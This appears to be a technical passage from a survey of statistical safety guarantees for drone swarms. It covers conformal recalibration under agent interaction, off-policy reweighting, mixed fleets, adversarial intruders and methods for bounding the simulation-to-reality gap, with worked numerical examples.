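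There seems to be no published test of either method on a large swarm with neural policies. A good first test would use a policy that collides about once in 10,000 flights. A million plain rollouts would contain about 100 collisions, enough to check the method's estimate and whether it had missed any common kind of collision.

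## Does the guarantee hold when agents change their behaviour?

A guarantee from sampled rollouts applies to a new flight only if the agents behave as they did in the sample. The conformal methods that Lindemann and colleagues survey, for example, need the new rollout to be exchangeable with the calibration rollouts. Using the guarantee can break this condition. When an agent's controller uses a prediction set to keep its distance from neighbours, the agent flies differently, and the neighbours' responses no longer follow the calibration distribution.

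### A margin that changes the errors

Suppose drones A and B fly towards each other in a corridor, and A plans its path around a forecast of B's. In the calibration rollouts, A leaves no margin for forecast errors, and the largest error is below 0.4 m in 95% of flights. The engineer therefore makes A stay an extra 0.4 m away from B's predicted path. A now swerves earlier and wider. This leaves B more room, so B returns to its own route sooner than it did in calibration, and the forecast error is larger.

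Suppose each metre of margin adds 0.5 m to each flight's largest error. A margin of 0.4 m then increases these errors by 0.2 m, so 95% coverage requires a margin of 0.6 m. If the engineer recalibrates and sets the margin to 0.6 m, the requirement rises to 0.7 m. The table continues the process, assuming the original errors are absolute values of normally distributed numbers.

| Round | Margin in use | Margin needed for 95% | Actual coverage |
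|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 m | 0.60 m | 67% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.70 m | 86% |
| 3 | 0.70 m | 0.75 m | 91% |
| 4 | 0.75 m | 0.775 m | 93% |

The margin approaches 0.8 m, where the margin in use equals the margin needed. It settles only because B's response is weak. If each metre of margin added 1.2 m of error, the successive margins would be 0.4 m, 0.88 m and 1.46 m, and would keep growing.

### Recalibrating until the margin settles

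*Who Moved My Distribution?* turns this repetition into an algorithm. The agents fly a batch of rollouts with the current margin q, and the engineer computes a fresh conformal threshold q̂ from them. The next margin is

q_new = (1−γ)q + γq̂

where γ was 0.8 or 0.9 in the main tests. The process stops when the margin hardly changes.

The paper proves convergence when L_MPC · L_CP < 1. L_MPC limits how far the distribution of flights can move per unit of change in the margin, and L_CP limits how far the threshold can move per unit of change in that distribution. Under this condition, each round multiplies the distance to a single fixed point by at most L_MPC · L_CP. In the two-drone example, L_MPC is 0.5 and L_CP is 1, both measured on the forecast errors.

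The paper argues that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, but this doesn't hold in general for the Wasserstein distance it uses, which is roughly the average amount by which flights shift. The threshold depends on flights near the 95th percentile. If the errors in the worst 10% of flights grow by 1 m and the rest stay the same, the average shift is 0.1 m but the threshold rises by 1 m. L_CP is then at least 10, and convergence would require L_MPC to be below 0.1.

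The tests used simulated vehicles that cross a circle and forecast each other's paths with a small neural network. With two agents, only one used a margin, and the target was to miss at most 15% of predictions. With three agents, all used margins, and the target was to miss at most 10%. A run succeeded if the main agent reached its goal within 30 seconds and no collision occurred. Each row of the table comes from 200 test runs.

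| Agents | Method | Collision rate | Missed predictions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No margin | 43.0% | n/a | 57.0% |
| 2 | Calibrated once | 0.0% | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated | 0.5% | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| 2 | Recalibrated, forecaster retrained | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| 3 | No margin | 35.2% | n/a | 24.5% |
| 3 | Calibrated once | 2.3% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| 3 | Recalibrated | 1.0% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
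| 3 | Recalibrated, forecaster retrained | 0.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

Calibrating the margin only once led to opposite errors in the two tests. With two agents, the margin was far too wide, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three, it was too narrow, and the forecasts missed four times as often as allowed. An engineer therefore can't assume that an outdated margin is wide enough.

The paper reports that success rates improved by up to 9.6%, which matches the relative gain with three agents, from 88.5% to 97.0% (8.5 percentage points). Retraining the forecaster seems to account for all of this gain, since recalibration alone gave 87.5%. With two agents, recalibration alone achieved most of the gain.

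Convergence is a weaker property than coverage after every update, because it concerns only the final margins, not the flights made before they settle. In the three-agent test with retraining, the share of missed predictions in the four rounds was 71%, 27%, 12% and 7%, so only the last round met the 10% target. Without retraining, the margins settled but began to change again when the process ran for longer, and the paper calls this fixed point unstable. Missed predictions do no harm in a simulator, but an operator who recalibrates on real flights faces the risk in the early rounds.

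### Coverage after every update

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, aim for a guarantee that holds after each update. They compare the same mission, with the same starting state and disturbances, under two margins. Suppose that changing the margin from r_old to r can raise the mission's score by at most κ|r − r_old|. If q is the threshold measured under the old margin, the new margin is valid when

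q + κ|r − r_old| ≤ r

The left side is the highest score a mission can have under the new margin if its score under the old margin was at most q. For the two drones, q is 0.4 m, r_old is zero and κ is 0.5, so the smallest valid margin is 0.8 m. The method reaches the settled value in one step and never uses the margins with low coverage.

The result is a PAC guarantee for each class of robot, such as ground vehicles or drones. Each mission provides one score per class, so the guarantee allows for dependence between robots in the same mission. The engineer can also allow some robots to exceed the margin, for example by requiring only four out of five to stay within it.

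The guarantee requires missions to be independent draws from one distribution and κ to be known before each update. It also requires a starting margin that already meets the target. The method returns to this starting margin if no margin satisfies the inequality.

With a single class, if q is below the old margin, the inequality allows one update to cover only 1/(1+κ) of the distance from the old margin to q, or about a tenth when κ is 9.4. If q is above the old margin and κ is 1 or more, no new margin satisfies the inequality, because each metre added to the margin may add at least a metre of error. The method can then only return to its starting margin.

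Cherenson and Panagou simulated three tasks, all with a coverage target of 90%:

| Task | Robots | Largest interacting team | κ for the two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a payload | 6 | 6 | 0.106 and 0.324 |
| Holding a formation among obstacles | 24 | 6 | 9.4 and 10.3 |
| Tracking a target | 40 | 10 | 1.6 and 11.6 |

In the payload task, coverage was 99.9% for the light drones and 96.1% for the heavy ones. In the other two tasks it stayed above 90% for both classes. Two simpler methods fell below the target coverage in the formation task. The first set κ to zero, which ignores the shift. The second updated each robot's margin without allowing for changes in the others' margins, and the drones' coverage fell below the target after the fifth update, which shows that a method that is correct for a single robot can fail when its neighbours recalibrate at the same time.

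The paper derives κ only for the payload task. For the other two tasks, it gives values without deriving them, so their coverage is an experimental result and depends on those values being large enough.

The twenty drones in the example may not have a finite κ. Flights can diverge suddenly when a drone switches to a new nearest neighbour, so a tiny change in margin can make the score jump by a fixed amount. The distribution of flights can still change smoothly, because few flights are close to such a switch at any given margin. Such a swarm could therefore satisfy the smoothness condition on L_MPC even if the bound for individual missions fails.

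### Reusing rollouts from an old policy

Retraining a policy also changes the distribution. Simulating new rollouts solves the problem if the data come from a simulator, but repeating real flights is expensive. As Cherenson and Panagou describe it, *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* instead reweights old rollouts by density ratios, which gives marginal coverage. For a swarm whose policies draw actions at random, the weight of a rollout is

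w = ∏ᵢ,ₜ π_new(aᵢ,ₜ | oᵢ,ₜ) / π_old(aᵢ,ₜ | oᵢ,ₜ)

Here aᵢ,ₜ is drone i's action at step t, oᵢ,ₜ is its observation, and π gives the probability density of that action under each policy. The physics and the weather cancel because they are the same under both policies. A rollout whose actions are typical of the new policy gets a large weight, and the conformal threshold becomes a weighted quantile of the scores.

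Multiplying so many ratios makes the weights extreme, as in importance sampling. If both policies draw actions from normal distributions whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, then after n decisions, N weighted rollouts give about as much information as N·e^(−n/100) ordinary ones.

| Change of policy | Decisions affected | Value of 10,000 old rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| One drone, for one second | 10 | about 9,000 |
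| Twenty drones, for one second | 200 | about 1,400 |
| One drone, for the whole flight | 300 | about 500 |
| Twenty drones, for the whole flight | 6,000 | about 10⁻²² |

In the last row, a new rollout would typically outweigh all 10,000 old ones together, so a valid threshold would be infinite. The means could differ by only about a hundredth of a standard deviation if the rollouts were to keep half their value. Reweighting fails completely if the policies are deterministic and choose different actions, because the old rollouts then contain none of the new policy's flights.

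### Fleets with different policies

Several companies may fly drones in the same airspace without controlling each other's policies. In *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated two delivery companies over a suburb of Dallas. Each had ten drones on routes that merged and crossed, and the drones could change only their speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as two drones coming within 100 m of each other. The table gives the average number of near mid-air collisions per episode, over 300 test episodes of about 12 minutes each.

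| Company A | Company B | B has weaker drones | Same drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rule-based | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Learned | Learned | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Learned | Rule-based | 0.006 | 0.14 |

Two learned policies were safer together than two rule-based ones, but the mixed pairing was the safest. When B had weaker drones, replacing its learned policy with the rule-based one reduced near collisions by a factor of about 37. (The exact factor is uncertain, since 0.006 per episode is only about two events in 300 episodes.)

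A guarantee for company A therefore depends on which company it meets. Suppose A calibrates on traffic in which nine out of ten encounters are with rule-based fleets and one is with a learned fleet. Using the figures for weaker drones, the average is 0.027 near collisions per episode, but the rate in encounters with the learned fleet is eight times higher. If B changes its policy, A's guarantee may no longer hold, even though A changed nothing.

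Sharifi and colleagues retrained the learned policies for each pairing, so they did not test what happens when two policies meet for the first time. Their results also can't show whether drones from different companies are more dangerous to each other than drones from the same one. When the learned fleets used different drones, about three quarters of near collisions involved both companies, but every merging point joined one company's route to the other's.

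### An opponent who watches the swarm

A statistical guarantee can fail against an opponent that chooses its actions after seeing what the swarm does, because no sampling distribution describes those choices. Suppose guard drones forecast an intruder's position one second ahead by assuming steady flight, and the error was below 1.3 m for 95% of past intruders. An intruder that can accelerate at 4 m/s² can be 2 m from the forecast position after one second. If it always waits until the guards have committed to a path and then turns hard, coverage is zero, even though the 95% was correct for the intruders in the sample.

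One option is to guard against every action within the opponent's physical limits. If those limits are correct, this protects the next mission whatever the opponent intends, but the reachable sets grow as quickly as those computed for every permitted input. After three seconds, the intruder could be 18 m from its forecast position. This approach is therefore useful mainly for avoiding collisions in the next few seconds.

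Muthali and colleagues reduce the sets by calibrating an interval of likely control actions, then computing every position those actions can produce. This suits ordinary traffic, but an opponent can deliberately choose an action outside the interval, so the smaller set again relies on agents behaving as they did in the past.

Another option is to name a family of opponents and test each one. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that distinguishes four tactics of attacking swarms, according to whether the attackers communicate and whether they use proportional navigation, a standard rule for steering towards a moving target. About 4,380 rollouts against each tactic, all without failure, would give 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1% against every one of the four. This bound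 holds whichever of the four the opponent picks before the flight. If the opponent can switch tactics every second, a 30-second flight allows 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, sequences, and the tests cover only the four without a switch.

The results also depend on how the simulator models the fight. Walton and colleagues compared several models in which defenders protect a valuable target. In one, defenders that were almost certainly destroyed kept repelling attackers. The planning software exploited this error, and the model greatly overestimated the target's chance of survival. A statistical guarantee based on such a model would have the same error.

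The third option is to adjust the margin after every mission. Muthali and colleagues use an online method of this kind, called Rolling Risk Control, which makes no assumption about the distribution. In its simplest form, the margin m changes by

m_new = m + η(miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the agent left its set and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 5% and η = 0.1 m, the margin grows by 9.5 cm after a miss and shrinks by 0.5 cm after a success. After T missions, it has changed by 0.1 m times the difference between the number of misses and 0.05T. If the margin always stays within a 2 m range, the miss rate must therefore be within 20/T of 5%. After 1,000 missions, that means between 3% and 7%.

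This argument works for any sequence of missions, even one that an opponent chooses, as long as the margin stays in that range. But the guarantee covers only the long-run frequency of misses. An opponent could fly predictably for 19 missions while the margin shrinks, then attack on the twentieth, and the miss rate would still be 5%. Muthali and colleagues state the result as a probability for the next prediction, given everything observed so far, but a guarantee on the long-run frequency doesn't imply this.

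Online adaptation is most useful when misses are frequent and do little harm, such as when a drone has to take a small detour. If a single miss can destroy the swarm, there may be no later missions in which to correct the margin. It is then safer to base immediate avoidance on the worst case that physical limits allow. Tests against named tactics can help the engineer choose between policies beforehand.

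## How much of the guarantee depends on the simulator?

More simulated rollouts reduce the sampling error but not the simulation gap, which is the difference between what the simulator and the real swarm do under the same conditions. For example, the real drones might collide in one flight in 200 because of an air current that the simulator omits. A million simulated rollouts without a collision would bound the simulated swarm's collision probability at three in a million, with 95% confidence. Ten million would lower the bound to 0.3 in a million, but the real swarm's collision probability would still be 0.5%.

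A claim about the real swarm also needs a bound on the simulator's error, and the evidence for that bound has to come from real flights or known physical limits. Neighbours and opponents can also shift the distribution of flights by reacting, but the gap between simulation and reality exists from the first flight, even if every agent follows its policy exactly.

### What swarm simulators leave out

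Simulators commonly simplify the airflow between drones. A rotor pushes air downwards, so a drone that passes beneath another loses lift and drops. If the simulator computes the forces on each drone separately, the simulated drone doesn't lose lift when it flies under a neighbour, and a policy trained in that simulator may do this often.

Simulators usually include some form of positioning error and wind, but with the wrong pattern. A simulator may add fresh random noise to every position reading, which averages out within a second, while real satellite positioning can drift by a metre or more and stay wrong for many seconds. Similarly, separate random gusts for each drone don't reproduce a gust front that crosses the formation.

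Many simulators also deliver messages between drones instantly and stop the flight when two drones touch. Stopping there is enough to count collisions, but predicting whether a damaged drone will fall into its neighbours and spread the collision requires a realistic model of contact.

Feedback can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose the simulator's prediction of a drone's position is off by 1 mm at each step, always in the same direction. If the closed loop shrinks existing deviations by 2% per step, because drones correct each other's mistakes, the total error levels off at 5 cm. If deviations persist unchanged, it reaches 30 cm after 300 steps. If they grow by 2% per step, because each drone slightly overreacts to its neighbours, it reaches 19 m over the same period. An error of a centimetre can also make a drone switch to a new nearest neighbour. A test of one drone for one step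 can't detect these effects, so the engineer has to compare complete simulated and real flights of the whole swarm.

### Eight drones outdoors

Few researchers make such comparisons. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling, verifying or assigning tasks to swarms. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% included one with more than three aircraft.

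Their own study consisted of 140 outdoor vehicle flights, including six swarm flights with eight quadrotors. Twice a second, each drone computed a box around the states it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If a drone's box overlapped a neighbour's, the drone braked and hovered. To test this, the operators interrupted a tracking mission and sent all eight drones to the same point. The drones all stopped without colliding.

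The study is useful as evidence about simulators, but not about the safety of learned swarms, because its drones used conventional flight controllers rather than neural policies. The simulated drones ran the same packaged software as the real ones, but all their messages arrived, without delay. In flight, each real drone received only about 60% of the expected messages. Delivery took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds on average, and a drone at its top speed of 10 m/s flies 3 to 6 m in that time.

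The simulator must match the pattern of message losses as well as the measured 60% delivery rate. If each message had an independent 40% chance of being lost, a drone would miss three in a row from a given neighbour 6% of the time. If the losses came in long outages, that figure could be nearly 40%, even though the average delivery rate would be the same.

Some of the differences were in timing rather than physics. The software was supposed to spend at most 5 milliseconds on each box, but it took up to 16 on the drones' small computers because it started another round of refinement whenever any time was left. Two of the eight drones also had worst-case delivery times of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 0.6 for the rest, although all eight had identical hardware and software. A simulator that gives every drone the same delays would not reproduce this difference.

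Phillips and colleagues calculate that the onboard computers could handle almost 4,000 agents, but they expect the radio network to fail long before that. The gap between simulation and reality therefore depends on the size of the swarm. A measurement with eight drones may underestimate the gap for twenty, because twenty drones have more messages to send over the same channel.

The flights are weak direct evidence of safety. Six independent swarm flights without a collision show only that the collision probability is at most 39%, with 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes that all six flights tested the same system, but the engineers changed the software between two phases of testing. Counting all 140 vehicle flights as samples would lower the bound to 2.1%, but eight drones in one flight are not eight independent samples, and the remaining flights can't show how eight drones interact.

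### Carrying the gap into the guarantee

If the engineer can quantify the gap, they can include it in the guarantee in one of three common ways. These measure the gap differently and weaken the guarantee by very different amounts. The table shows the effect for the twenty drones.

| What the engineer knows | Effect on the guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every drone stays within δ of its simulated position | Separation shrinks by up to 2δ | With δ = 0.15 m, simulated drones must stay 0.8 m apart |
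| The two distributions of flights have a total-variation distance of at most τ | Failure probability rises by up to τ | With τ = 0.01, a simulated 10⁻⁶ supports only about 0.01 |
| No kind of flight is more than M times as likely in reality as in simulation | Failure probability rises by up to a factor of M | With M = 10, a simulated 10⁻⁶ supports 10⁻⁵ |

### Errors in position

In the position method, the engineer keeps the same rollouts but raises the required separation from 0.5 m to 0.8 m. If two drones are 0.8 m apart in simulation, and each is at most 0.15 m from its simulated position, they are at least 0.5 m apart in reality. The failure probability doesn't change, so the method can support even a claimed failure probability of one in a million.

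The bound on the simulator's error has to hold for every drone at every step of every flight. To check it, the engineer has to record the starting state and wind of a real flight, replay them in the simulator and compare the two flights. If 59 such pairs all stay within 0.15 m of each other, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most 5% of flights exceed that limit. Any of those flights could end in a collision, so the real collision probability is then at most the simulated probability plus 5%. The engineer can drop the 5% only if some physical limit guarantees that the error never exceeds 0.15 m.

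The required separation can also become impractically large. Phillips and colleagues allowed for a positioning error of 1.5 m per drone. If a simulator assumed perfect positioning but each real drone could be that far from its estimated position, the twenty drones would have to stay 3.5 m apart in simulation.

Doubling δ is pessimistic when drones share their errors. If the real wind carries the whole formation 10 cm further than the simulated wind does, the distances between drones don't change. It is therefore better to directly measure the error in the distance between drones and subtract that once.

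Pantazis and Chong derive a bound that needs only an average error. When fitting the sets, they let each sampled trajectory move by any amount up to R, and they penalise, but don't forbid, trajectories that end up outside. If the real distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance μ of the sampled one, the chance that a new trajectory leaves the sets is at most

ε + μ/R

where ε bounds the chance that a trajectory from the sampled distribution can leave the sets after moving by up to R. Since μ is an average over the best possible matching of simulated and real trajectories, at most a share μ/R of them can be more than R away from their match. For the rest, ε already allows for the difference.

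For the drones, the distance between two flights is the largest displacement of any drone at any step. If this distance averages 2 cm, R must be 2 m to keep the added term at 1%, and 20 km to keep it at one in a million. A small average error is therefore useful for ordinary coverage but useless for rare events, because the average doesn't limit how wrong the simulator is on its worst flights.

Pantazis and Chong tested the bound on their two-variable system. They fitted sets to 1,000 trajectories in each of five experiments, then drew 3,000 test trajectories with slightly shifted averages and about 5% more spread. The share of test trajectories that left the sets stayed below the bound for every shape they tried. This is a weak test if the bound was loose, which depends on R. The paper gives μ as 0.0243 but doesn't state R for this test. If R were 0.03, as in the main experiment, and distances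 were measured the same way, the added term would be 81 percentage points.

### Differences in probability

The total-variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that simulation and reality give to the same event. If it is at most 0.01, an event with probability one in a million in simulation has a probability of at most 0.010001 in reality. An engineer can use this bound without matching individual flights or knowing where the simulator is wrong. The bound is loose because a distance of 0.01 allows 1% of real flights to behave in any way, including ending in collisions that never occur in simulation.

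Hashemi and colleagues use this distance to extend their conformal reachable sets to a shifted distribution. To cover a share 1−ε of real flights when the distance is at most τ, the engineer calibrates the threshold to cover a share 1−ε+τ of simulated flights, with a small correction for the number of calibration rollouts. For example, if τ is 0.15, a set calibrated at 95% covers at least 80% of real flights. If τ is at least ε, the simulated share would have to be 100% or more, so the method can't guarantee the desired coverage with any finite threshold.

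Only the distance between the two score distributions matters, and it can't be larger than the distance between the distributions of complete flights. This helps a lot because a score is one number, while a flight of the twenty drones consists of tens of thousands of numbers.

The tests used a neural-controlled quadcopter with twelve state variables and an unstable oscillator with two. In each case the "real" system was a second simulation with more noise. For the quadcopter, the noise variance was 1.8 or 2.2 times as large. The table shows how often the score of a flight in the noisier simulation stayed within the calibrated threshold.

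| Test | Distance allowed for | Required coverage | With the correction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter, noisier | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
| Oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

Without the correction, every threshold fell short of its target, but the effect on the reachable sets varied. The quadcopter's sets were large enough to contain all 10,000 test flights with or without the correction, while the oscillator's set covered 95.9% with it and 56.5% without it.

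The experiments show that the correction works when τ is known. To find τ, Hashemi and colleagues compared 300,000 trajectories from each simulation, and nobody could collect that many from real drones. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 real flights and wants to bound the difference between how often real and simulated scores exceed any threshold. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. Even with a perfect simulator, the engineer could therefore use this method to claim only that the collision probability is at most 4.3%. If none of the 1,000 real flights had a collision, those flights alone would support a bound of 0.3%.

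More careful statistics would improve the 4.3%, but not enough to support a one-in-a-million claim. Ruling out a fault that affects one real flight in a million takes as many real flights as testing the swarm directly, so this distance is most useful for modest claims, such as 80% or 90% coverage.

### Ratios of probability

Multiplying a tiny simulated probability increases it less than adding to it does. If no kind of flight is more than ten times as likely in reality as in simulation, an event with a simulated probability of one in a million has a real probability of at most one in 100,000. But the engineer needs to know the ratio for every kind of flight, including those too rare for anyone to have seen. The ratio is infinite if real drones can do something that simulated ones never do, such as being forced down by a neighbour's rotors.

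The ratio also compounds over a flight. If the simulator draws a fresh gust at each of 300 steps, and each gust can be up to 1.1 times as likely in reality as in simulation, the ratio for the flight can reach 1.1³⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10¹².

This method suits quantities that the simulator draws once per flight from a known distribution, such as the average wind speed. The engineer can keep the ratio small by simulating rougher conditions than expected. Suppose the real deviation from the forecast wind has a normal distribution with a mean of zero. If the simulator uses the same distribution with a 20% larger standard deviation, no deviation is more than 1.2 times as likely in reality as in the simulator. If the simulator's standard deviation is too small, the ratio has no upper limit, because the simulator underrepresents larger deviations more and more severely.

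### Measuring the gap on real robots

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) presented an early method for measuring the gap between simulator and hardware with a statistical guarantee. They used a four-legged robot and the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech. They represented both kinds of robot with a simple model that has a position and a heading.

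The measurement takes four steps:

1. Send the robot to a random position.
2. Give it a random command.
3. After one time step of the model, record the difference between the robot's actual state and the model's prediction.
4. Repeat, and use the largest difference as the gap.

The gap between the simulator and the hardware can be bounded with a scenario program that has one free parameter. On the Robotarium, 600 observations gave a bound of 0.198, in a measure that combines metres and radians. With 95% confidence, at least 99.5% of further observations from the same procedure will stay below this bound, and a total of 2,400 observations were consistent with that. For a four-legged robot, 100 observations gave a bound that holds for at least 97% of further observations, with the same confidence.

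Akella and colleagues then added a random disturbance of up to this size to every step of the simulation, and adjusted the controllers until they could say with 95% confidence that the controllers would succeed in at least 99% of simulated scenarios. The scenarios contained obstacles, and on the Robotarium also three moving robots that the controller didn't command. The chosen controllers succeeded in all 40 further trials on the Robotarium and all 10 on the four-legged robot. On their own, these trials show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 7.2% on the Robotarium and 26% on the four-legged robot.

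The controllers needed no further tuning on the real robots, which is encouraging. But the guarantee on the gap covers only a single step, and a scenario could last 200 steps. If each step had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the guaranteed gap, 63% of scenarios would exceed it at least once. A flight of the twenty drones has 6,000 drone steps, so limiting this risk to 1% over the whole flight by adding up the risk from each step would take about 1.8 million independent observations.

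The disturbances are also independent from step to step, but real errors often persist. If each disturbance is a random number between −1 and 1 cm, the total after 200 steps is typically about 8 cm. A robot that drifts 1 cm to the left at every step stays within the same limit but is 2 m off course by then. A safer simulation would include constant disturbances and, for drones, measurements taken while other drones fly nearby.

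### Gaps that vary with the state

A single bound on the gap is needlessly loose in calm flight if the simulator is accurate there but poor in sharp turns. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) replace the single bound with a function of the state and the command. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random noise. At each point of a fine grid of states, they run the simulator 1,000 times per command and average the results. They then fit a function that bounds the difference between this average and the model's prediction, with an allowance for the spaces between grid points. This requires limits on the noise variance and on how sharply the model and the simulator can change between grid points.

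In the main test, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from the same team's earlier work, which ignored the simulator's noise, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from the same starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, which puts an upper bound of 0.3% on its collision probability from that starting point. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours of simulation. In a second test, a controller kept the average path of a simulated pendulum within its limits.

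The formal guarantee, which holds with a probability of 95.95% for the wheeled robot, covers only the average path. If half of the runs hit a wall on the left and half hit a wall on the right, the average path would run safely down the middle. The gap function is also puzzlingly large, allowing the robot's position to be wrong by about 11 cm in each step, while the robot can drive only 1 cm in that time. No controller could keep a robot away from obstacles if the worst such error occurred at every step, so the 1,000 runs are better evidence than the theorem.

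Sangeerth and colleagues used no data from real robots. They assume the detailed simulator is close to reality and leave measuring the gap on real systems to future work. Their function therefore lets an engineer design a controller on a model that needs little computation and carry the result over to a simulator that needs much more, but not yet to real drones.

A grid would also be impractical for a swarm. With only ten values for each of the drones' 120 state variables, it would have 10¹²⁰ points.

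### Multi-fidelity testing

Multi-fidelity testing combines many cheap, rough tests with a few expensive, accurate ones. The cheap test might treat each drone as a moving point, a slower one might compute the airflow, and the most accurate one is a real flight. The simplest way to combine two levels is to average the cheap results and add a correction from flights performed at both levels:

estimate = average of N simulated flights + average of (real − simulated) over n paired flights

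If the flights are independent and come from the same distribution of conditions, this estimate is right on average, however bad the simulator is. A good simulator only makes it more precise. Suppose an engineer is estimating the drones' average closest approach. If the real and simulated values have equal variance and a correlation of 0.95, their difference has a tenth of that variance. With enough simulated flights, 100 real flights are then about as informative as 1,000 would be without a simulator.

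This gain disappears when collisions are rare. Suppose the engineer runs 1,000 pairs of real and simulated flights and sees no collisions. With 95% confidence, the real and simulated outcomes differ in at most 0.3% of pairs, so the real collision probability is at most 0.3 percentage points above the simulated one. The 1,000 real flights alone would show, with the same confidence, that the real collision probability is at most 0.3%.

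A simulator can still help engineers choose which conditions to test in real flights. If dense encounters make up 1% of missions, 300 real flights with dense encounters and no failures bound the failure rate in such missions at 1% and their contribution to the overall risk at 0.01%. The remaining missions need separate evidence. If the engineer skips them because they looked safe in simulation, the guarantee again depends on the simulator.

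*Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) combines the two levels to bound the worst case instead of an average. It searches for the conditions with the lowest simulated safety score, then separately for the conditions where real and simulated scores differ most. The real score is at least the lowest simulated score minus the largest difference. For example, if the lowest simulated separation were 0.9 m and the largest difference 0.25 m, the real separation would be at least 0.65 m.

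Both searches use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next test where the outcome could be most extreme. Only the search for the largest difference needs real runs; the search for the worst score does not. The bound holds with a chosen probability, but it applies to the expected score under each set of conditions, so a single run can still fail. It also requires the score to vary smoothly with the conditions, within a limit the engineer must know. The score for the twenty drones may not meet this requirement, because the drones suddenly switch neighbours.

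### Accrediting a simulator

Armed forces often require a formal decision before they rely on a simulator. The US Department of Defense divides the process into three tasks. Verification checks that the software implements the intended model. Validation examines how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is the official decision that the simulator is acceptable for a specific purpose.

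A simulator accredited for training operators may not model airflow between drones, so that accreditation doesn't show that its collision counts are accurate. For the twenty drones, the decision might cover flights with at least 3 m between drones and winds of up to 8 m/s. The sampling distribution then has to stay within those limits. If 5% of real missions have stronger winds, the simulated evidence doesn't apply to them, and the engineer has to add as much as 5 percentage points to the failure probability or forbid flying in such weather.

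Accreditation also ties the evidence to a specific software version. This prevents a common mistake, where an engineer validates one version, improves the airflow model, and then reports rollouts from the new version with validation data from the old one.

Validating a simulator does not by itself produce a value for δ, τ or M. An official can accept a simulator because experts find its flights realistic, which may be reasonable but gives the engineer nothing to put into a formula. Validation contributes to the statistical claim when it reports measured errors from complete flights of the whole swarm and the number of those flights.

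The collision bound depends heavily on how those measurements are reported. Suppose the validation report gives only the average of each flight's largest position error, which is 5 cm. Up to a third of flights could then have an error above 15 cm, so requiring 0.8 m in simulation would give a collision bound of about 33%. If the report instead lists the largest error of each of 300 independent flights, and all are below 15 cm, the same requirement supports a bound of about 1% with 95% confidence.
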